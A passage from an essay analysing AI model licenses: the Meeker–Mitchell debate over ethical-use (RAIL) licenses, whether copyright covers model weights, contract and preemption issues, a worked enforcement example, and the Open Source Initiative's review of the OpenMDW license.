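Meeker's third objection was that a license is a poor tool for controlling behavior. At best, she wrote, the owner can get a court to stop someone from using the software, but cannot make anyone behave well. Mitchell called this her strongest point, but replied that owners who cannot catch every violation may still achieve a lot by enforcing the license where they can, especially if the users who worry them most are public companies.

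Contractor and colleagues also rely on deterrence. They expect companies to police themselves to avoid lawsuits, because company lawyers review licenses before staff may use a tool. This is plausible for a bank or a hospital, but not for an anonymous harasser, who has no lawyers reviewing licenses. Contractor and colleagues concede that an independent developer may be unable to take on a large corporation, and they suggest public lists of violations and volunteer lawyers. Three years later, McDuff and colleagues still found tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". A code scanner can find a RAIL component in a program but may not show what people do with it.

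Even a developer with money and evidence may not know who can sue. Meeker noted in her slides only that the flow-down requirements "are unclear". Mitchell had explained the problem a few months earlier in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*. Anyone who passes the model on must include the limits as "an enforceable provision", but the license does not state who may enforce them. He imagined BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOM, releasing a model, a company improving it, and somebody using the improved version to harass him online. He could not tell whether he could sue the harasser, whether BigScience could, or whether the company had to. Better drafting could fix this. Mitchell suggested giving victims an explicit right to enforce the terms, and Downing outlined two possible structures of her own.

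Finally, Meeker argued that "good old-fashioned advocacy" works better than ethos licensing, which she called "a publicity stunt". In September 2019 a programmer learned that Chef, a software company he had once worked for, had a contract with ICE. He took down Chef Sugar, a library he maintained that many of Chef's users relied on. Chef quickly restored the code elsewhere, but the controversy continued until the company promised not to renew its ICE contracts. Meeker credited public pressure for that promise and called the takedown "toothless".

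Mitchell asked why activists should not do both. He wrote that labor and human-rights campaigners already know how to organize, and are being told to use every method except the one that worked for Richard Stallman. Meeker's own examples give him some support. She praised Anti-996, itself a license, for starting a broad discussion of working conditions. The Chef case is limited evidence for either side, because the programmer withdrew code rather than adding ethical terms to it, and nobody can know whether the pressure would have built up without the disruption. If the aim is publicity, though, a license is a burdensome way to get it, because its terms keep binding users after the news coverage ends.

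### Who should prevent misuse?

The Free Software Foundation came out against RAILs in April 2026, on more absolute grounds than Meeker's. According to a summary reposted in wxie's *RAIL* (2026), any software license that denies users their freedom is "by definition nonfree and unethical". Meeker could hardly accept that, since she has written licenses that deny some users Freedom Zero for commercial reasons. In passages quoted in Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*, the Foundation also complained that RAILs do not require developers to release the training data or source code that would give users control. The same complaint applies to Meeker's Open Weights proposal.

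Instead of use restrictions, the Foundation wants government and community support for software that respects users' freedom, and more programs under strong copyleft. This might produce better tools, but it would not stop someone from using one for fraud. In an earlier statement, reported in Slashdot's *FSF*, the Foundation objected that Meta's Llama 3.1 license gives the company powers that belong to elected lawmakers. That is a good argument against letting companies write the rules, but only if lawmakers write rules themselves.

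In 2023 Meeker encouraged people who wanted ethical limits to take part in legislation, but by 2026 she was wary of it. She told Stanford Law School that government control of AI in any "fine-tuned and significant way" would hamper the technology and create risks of surveillance. She expected American states to produce a "crazy quilt" of regulations, the same phrase she had used for ethos licenses in 2019. She noted that the EU's rules depend on how people use AI rather than on the AI itself, but thought they would be hard to follow. She also proposed that governments use only open models, which would not address misuse by private parties.

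She also denied that open models are inherently riskier than closed ones. Nobody fully understands either kind, she said, and in her experience people used to blame open source software for problems unrelated to its being open. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of hidden flaws, but it doesn't address the fear of deliberate misuse. As Contractor and colleagues pointed out, a company that offers a model as an online service can cut off a user who breaks the rules. Once it has released the weights, it cannot take them back, and as Mitchell wrote of the RAILs, no license can restore all the control a developer gives up by releasing its work.

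Meeker came close to conceding this. She said that AI is risky because of its "uncontrolled nature", not its "open nature", and that society has to decide what to do about that. But the two are hard to separate for open weights as she defines them, because by design nobody controls a model that anyone may use for any purpose. She mentioned an article warning that people could use open models to recreate smallpox, and acknowledged that neither open nor controlled release is obviously better. Asked whether there should be central control, she said she would "probably lean on the side of no".

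Her position leaves the ordinary law against fraud, harassment and discrimination as the obvious way to prevent misuse, since it applies whatever tool the offender used. That would be a coherent answer for harms that courts can punish and compensate afterwards. It also avoids a problem with central control that Hugging Face experienced when the guardrails on closed models kept it from using them against an attack. But it is a poor answer for a released pathogen. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) warn that adversaries can use open releases to save years of work and billions of dollars, but they also reject the premise that a model must be either "open" or "closed". This suggests a narrower rule than the general control Meeker opposes, restricting only the release of models with especially dangerous abilities. To work, such a rule would have to apply before the weights are published, when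 a license does not yet have a user to bind.

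## Whether a license on model weights binds anyone

After a developer publishes its weights, a license can restrict the people who download them only if it rests on a legal right. For software, that right is copyright, but it is doubtful that copyright covers weights, at least in the United States. This doubt matters far more for a RAIL than for a permissive license. If nobody owns the weights, the developer may have no power to impose a RAIL's restrictions, whereas a permissive license only allows what was already lawful.

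### The case against copyright in weights

A copyright license can only permit what copyright would otherwise forbid. US copyright protects only expression that a human created. Weights come from an automated process, and they are functional, meaning they do a job rather than express anything. So a developer may have no copyright in them to license.

Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that weights are largely not copyrightable. They say weights are in effect the "procedure" that makes up an AI's functionality, and the US Copyright Act does not protect procedures.

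The requirement of a human author is well settled. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the refusal to register a picture because the applicant had named a machine as its only author. A developer could argue that people shaped its model by choosing the data, designing the network and deciding when to stop training. Photographers, after all, own the copyright in images a camera records automatically, because they choose the framing and light. But those choices are visible in the picture, while no engineer chose or could have predicted the individual numbers in a file of weights. Selecting and arranging the training data may support a copyright in the dataset, but the weights do not reproduce that arrangement.

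The argument that weights can't be copyrighted because they are functional is easier to attack, since software is also functional and Congress protects it anyway. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of statements or instructions that a computer uses to bring about a certain result, and a lawyer could argue that weights fit that definition. But copyright in a program protects the way a programmer wrote it, and nobody wrote the weights, so this objection still faces the lack of a human author.

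The case against copyright in model weights is stronger than the case for it, but it isn't certain. The open source lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026) said in *For Approval*, a discussion of a new AI license, "We don't know yet what, if any, legal regime might protect models."

### What Meeker has said about it

In her April 2023 slides, Meeker wrote that machine learning models "are not software" but collections of weights, which she described as probabilities about the next word or phrase. She noted that copyright does not protect short phrases or stock elements of a genre. She concluded that training probably doesn't copy protectable material or produce a derivative work of the data, and is "probably fair use" if it does, though she said the issue was unsettled.

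These statements are about a novelist whose book a company used for training. They rule out one possible source of copyright in the weights, because if the weights contain none of the novelist's protected expression, any expression in them must come from the company. Meeker did not draw this conclusion, and it does not settle whether the company owns the weights.

Meeker came closest to addressing the question in her 2026 interview with Stanford Law School, where she raised the issue of users' legal rights in weights but did not say which law, if any, protects them. The Open Weights model license of 2023 does not depend on the answer, because it permits whatever would otherwise infringe the licensor's rights without asserting that the licensor has any in the weights.

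### Trade secrets, databases and contracts

A company that keeps its model weights on its own servers can protect them as a trade secret. It loses that protection if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, because they are no longer secret. A company that shares its weights only with chosen partners under a confidentiality agreement has a stronger claim to trade secret protection, but such sharing is not an open release.

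In her handbook *Open (Source) for Business*, Meeker recounts an older dispute in which a company published first and asserted its rights later. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued over the BSD operating system in 1992, claiming that BSD contained proprietary code and trade secrets. The court refused a preliminary injunction in 1993, doubting the claims partly because AT&T had distributed thousands of copies of an earlier Unix version without proper copyright notices. Copyright no longer requires notices, but the case shows that a court may ask whether a right exists before it asks whether anyone broke the terms.

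The European Union gives a separate right to people who invest substantially in a database. This right fits models poorly, although Chestek thought it might apply to them. The EU's directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means nothing without the rest. The EU's highest court has also held that the investment must go into obtaining existing material, not into creating new data. The right also generally belongs to makers based in the EU, so most American and Chinese developers could not claim it.

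Contract is the best alternative to copyright. A promise can bind the person who makes it even if the other side owns no copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a US appeals court enforced a license that barred commercial use of a telephone directory on disc, although it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. But the person must have agreed to the terms. An "accept" button on a download page is good evidence of agreement, much better than a license file in a folder.

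A contract claim can also fail through preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect the same rights as copyright. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics it does not own, accused Google of copying them in breach of its terms. An appeals court rejected that claim in 2022 because it was effectively a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley note that the result can depend on which circuit, or regional appeals court, hears the case. They expect terms that ban competition to be more vulnerable to preemption than terms that ban harmful uses. If so, the ban on using Llama to improve rival models, which Meta dropped from the license, was more vulnerable than the use policy it kept.

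### Conditions, restrictions and remedies

In her 2019 essay on ethos licenses, Meeker called the difference between a restriction and a condition "arcane but crucial". Her example of a restriction was the Lerna license, which barred named organizations from using the software. The Anti-996 license made permission depend on obeying labor law. She considered this a properly written condition, so she thought Anti-996 came closest of the ethos licenses to meeting the Open Source Definition. She acknowledged that some people still thought it failed, perhaps because its conditions had nothing to do with using the software or exercising the copyright.

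Mitchell replied that "condition" is a legal term and "restriction" is not. Lawyers distinguish conditions from covenants, which are promises. Ignoring a condition of a copyright license may infringe copyright, while breaking a covenant is a breach of contract. Mitchell also showed that one can rewrite any condition as a restriction. For example, the GPL's condition that people share their source code becomes a ban on distributing changed copies without the source code. In his view, open source lawyers call a condition a restriction when they dislike it.

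Mitchell is right about the wording, and his objection weakens Meeker's use of the distinction to judge whether a license is open. The legal distinction behind it still matters. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court held that players who used bots in the game World of Warcraft had broken a promise but had not infringed copyright, because the ban on bots was unrelated to copying or any other act that copyright reserves to the owner. A RAIL's ban on giving medical advice looks much like the ban on bots, while its flow-down clause is tied to distribution, which copyright does reserve to the owner. If the weights aren't protected by copyright, nobody needs the license's permission, so breaking a condition has no consequence and only a promise could bind the user.

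Meeker has given two accounts of what an owner can win in court. In 2019 she wrote that if an ethos license imposes conditions, the only "real remedy" for violating them is an injunction against using the software. In her 2023 slides she wrote that copyright remedies may be all that are available and that "they are only economic remedies". Read as complete lists, the two accounts contradict each other, and US copyright law offers both injunctions and money. She was clearly still aware of injunctions in 2023, because on another slide in the same set she warned that injunctive relief in the Software Freedom Conservancy's lawsuit against the television maker Vizio would make companies much more cautious about open source.

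The two accounts can be partly reconciled. A developer that gives its software away has little lost income to claim, so an injunction is the more useful remedy. By "economic" Meeker may have meant that copyright protects the owner's commercial interest and not the people a user harms. Her point in 2019 was that no copyright remedy compels good behavior, and that holds on either account. But she does not appear to have explained the change, and if "only economic" means only money, it is wrong, because a copyright owner can also seek an injunction.

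### A worked example

Suppose A releases a language model under a RAIL that forbids medical advice. B fine-tunes it and republishes it under the MIT license, leaving out A's terms. C, who has never dealt with A, downloads B's version and runs a chatbot that tells patients what dose to take. Meeker has not discussed this case. The table gives the likely position under US law.

| Claim | If copyright covers A's weights | If it does not |
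|---|---|---|
| A against B | Copyright infringement, and breach of contract if B accepted the terms | Breach of contract only, if B accepted the terms |
| A against C | Copyright infringement | Probably none, because C promised A nothing |
| B against C | None, because B's terms allow any purpose | None |
| A patient against C | Ordinary law, such as negligence | The same |

If copyright protects the weights, A has a good case against B, who distributed a changed copy outside the license. A can also pursue C, because B could not give away rights that belonged to A. Ignorance is no defense to infringement, though it can reduce the damages. C might reply that A's license extends to everyone who receives the model. But to rely on that license, C would also have to accept its ban on medical advice, and A could then sue for breach of that promise.

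Without copyright, A has a claim only against B, and not against C, the only one who did what the RAIL was written to prevent. Even if B clicked "accept", A would struggle to prove a financial loss from the misuse of a free model. A court could order B to take its version down, but could not recall the copies that others have downloaded. B could also argue that copyright law preempts A's claim, since a promise about how to redistribute a model resembles the control over distribution that copyright gives an owner.

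The patient's claim against C doesn't depend on the license, but the patient might also try to enforce the RAIL as someone it was meant to protect. The Vizio case offers a partial model because, as Meeker's slides point out, the Conservancy is not an author of the software and did not sue for copyright infringement. She warned that the Conservancy's theory of who may sue could lead to "uncoordinated and frequent enforcement". Supporters of RAILs might welcome that, but even this theory requires a contract that binds the defendant, and C may never have made one.

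The flow-down clause is supposed to carry the restrictions to strangers, but it is weakest against them because a contract binds only the people who agree to it. If there is no copyright in the weights, one person who passes the model on without the terms can free everyone who gets it from them.

### Enforcement so far

Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no model creator had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or an injunction. Some had suspended accounts, which does not work against people who have downloaded the weights. Meta reportedly sent a notice in 2026 to Heretic, a project for removing refusals from language models, but a notice does not establish that a license is enforceable.

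Governments have nevertheless relied on these terms. Henderson and Lemley note that when a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited the uses its Llama 2 policy prohibited. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models. Henderson and Lemley would rather have statutes separate good uses from bad, because private terms can also discourage honest research and restrain competition. They admit that this approach leaves developers with even fewer ways to prevent misuse.

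An unenforceable license may still influence careful companies. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide from the law firm Cooley, advises that for many organizations the license is the first legal issue with an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. RAIL's promoters hope that company lawyers will do much of the enforcing, and this advice supports that hope, but having lawyers do this also brings the compliance costs that Meeker objected to.

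### OpenMDW, one license for everything in a release

The Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open source projects, has tried to make the question of ownership matter less. It released the OpenMDW license with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025 and version 1.1 in May 2026. The license lets people use the "Model Materials" in any way they like. These are the model, its weights, and any data, documentation and software that come with it under the license. The permission covers copyrights, patents, trade secrets and database rights, so users do not have to work out which right protects which file.

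Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, explained that existing open source licenses were written mainly for software and might not expressly cover weights or database rights. Academic researchers had also found it hard to choose a separate license for each part of a release. Under OpenMDW, people who redistribute the material must keep the license and any applicable notices. The license does not restrict the model's output.

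Dolan named Steve Winslow as the license's primary editor and did not mention Meeker. Her name also does not appear among the posters in the Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026), which covers the first weeks of the license's public review. Still, OpenMDW does much of what the 2023 Open Weights license was meant to do. Both cover more than the weights, allow use for any purpose and let the publisher decide what to include, so neither requires anyone to disclose training data. Unlike the earlier license, OpenMDW explicitly covers database rights and ends the permission of users who bring certain lawsuits.

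Developers have also adopted it. According to Dolan, NVIDIA had put 19 models under version 1.1 by August 2026 and Arcee AI had moved six of its Trinity models to it, while ByteDance had used version 1.0 for its Seed-X series. In *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape*, on the project's blog, cross (2026) counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers. That is a respectable start, though a tiny number compared with the hundreds of thousands of licensed models on Hugging Face.

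The license cannot create rights where the law provides none. Under its first sentence, anyone who exercises the rights it grants accepts its terms. If no right covers the weights, a person who uses only the weights may not be exercising any granted right, and so may not have accepted the terms. This matters little because the license imposes so few requirements.

### The Open Source Initiative's review

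Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative on August 13, 2026. The Initiative appears not to have made a decision by early December. John Colagioia, a newcomer to the mailing list, asked what rights the license could grant if a model is a list of formulas that no human wrote. Chestek answered that a release would probably include other material that copyright does protect, and that the license shouldn't fail merely because enforcing it might not depend on copyright.

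Chestek had a different objection to version 1.1. Under version 1.0, users lose their license if they sue someone for patent infringement over the Model Materials, and version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits. Suppose a programmer who uses an OpenMDW model discovers that the publisher has copied her MIT-licensed code into the release without the required notice. If she sues, she loses her license to the model. Chestek argued that someone can infringe a patent without copying anything, whereas copyright infringement requires deliberate copying, so the clause would penalize the innocent party.

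Dolan replied that the programmer keeps her code and every legal remedy, and loses only the right to continue using a model that she has told a court is unlawful. He drew a comparison to SCO, a company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while still distributing Linux. He also pointed out that the Initiative had approved licenses with broad termination clauses before. Richard Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer, disagreed, arguing in another message in *For Approval* that the clause could be seen as discriminating against open source developers who enforce their own licenses.

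Dolan's answer works for someone who can easily switch models. It is less convincing for a small company that has built its product on the model and then finds its own code inside, because suing would put that product at risk. But if no right covers the weights, the company could sue and keep using them, and the clause would threaten only its use of the accompanying code and documentation.

Chestek also objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the material. She thought it might impose a duty that a user could breach. Dolan called it a disclaimer and offered to explain this in the project's FAQ. The Commons Clause had the same weakness of relying on an FAQ to clarify its text. Chestek was willing to consider approving version 1.0 if the ambiguity was removed, but Dolan pointed out that models already released would keep the old text.

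The reviewers also debated how strictly to judge OpenMDW. Fontana, in remarks that Dolan quoted, argued that OpenMDW is also a "plain old software license", so the Initiative should not apply a looser standard just because the license covers AI. He might have viewed a license for weights alone differently. McCoy Smith, whom Fontana (2026) quoted in *For Approval*, replied that the Initiative has no looser standard for AI and judges such licenses against both the Open Source Definition and the OSAID. Because OpenMDW covers the whole release, it doesn't have to settle what protects the weights, but it also has to satisfy reviewers who are protecting the rules for ordinary code.
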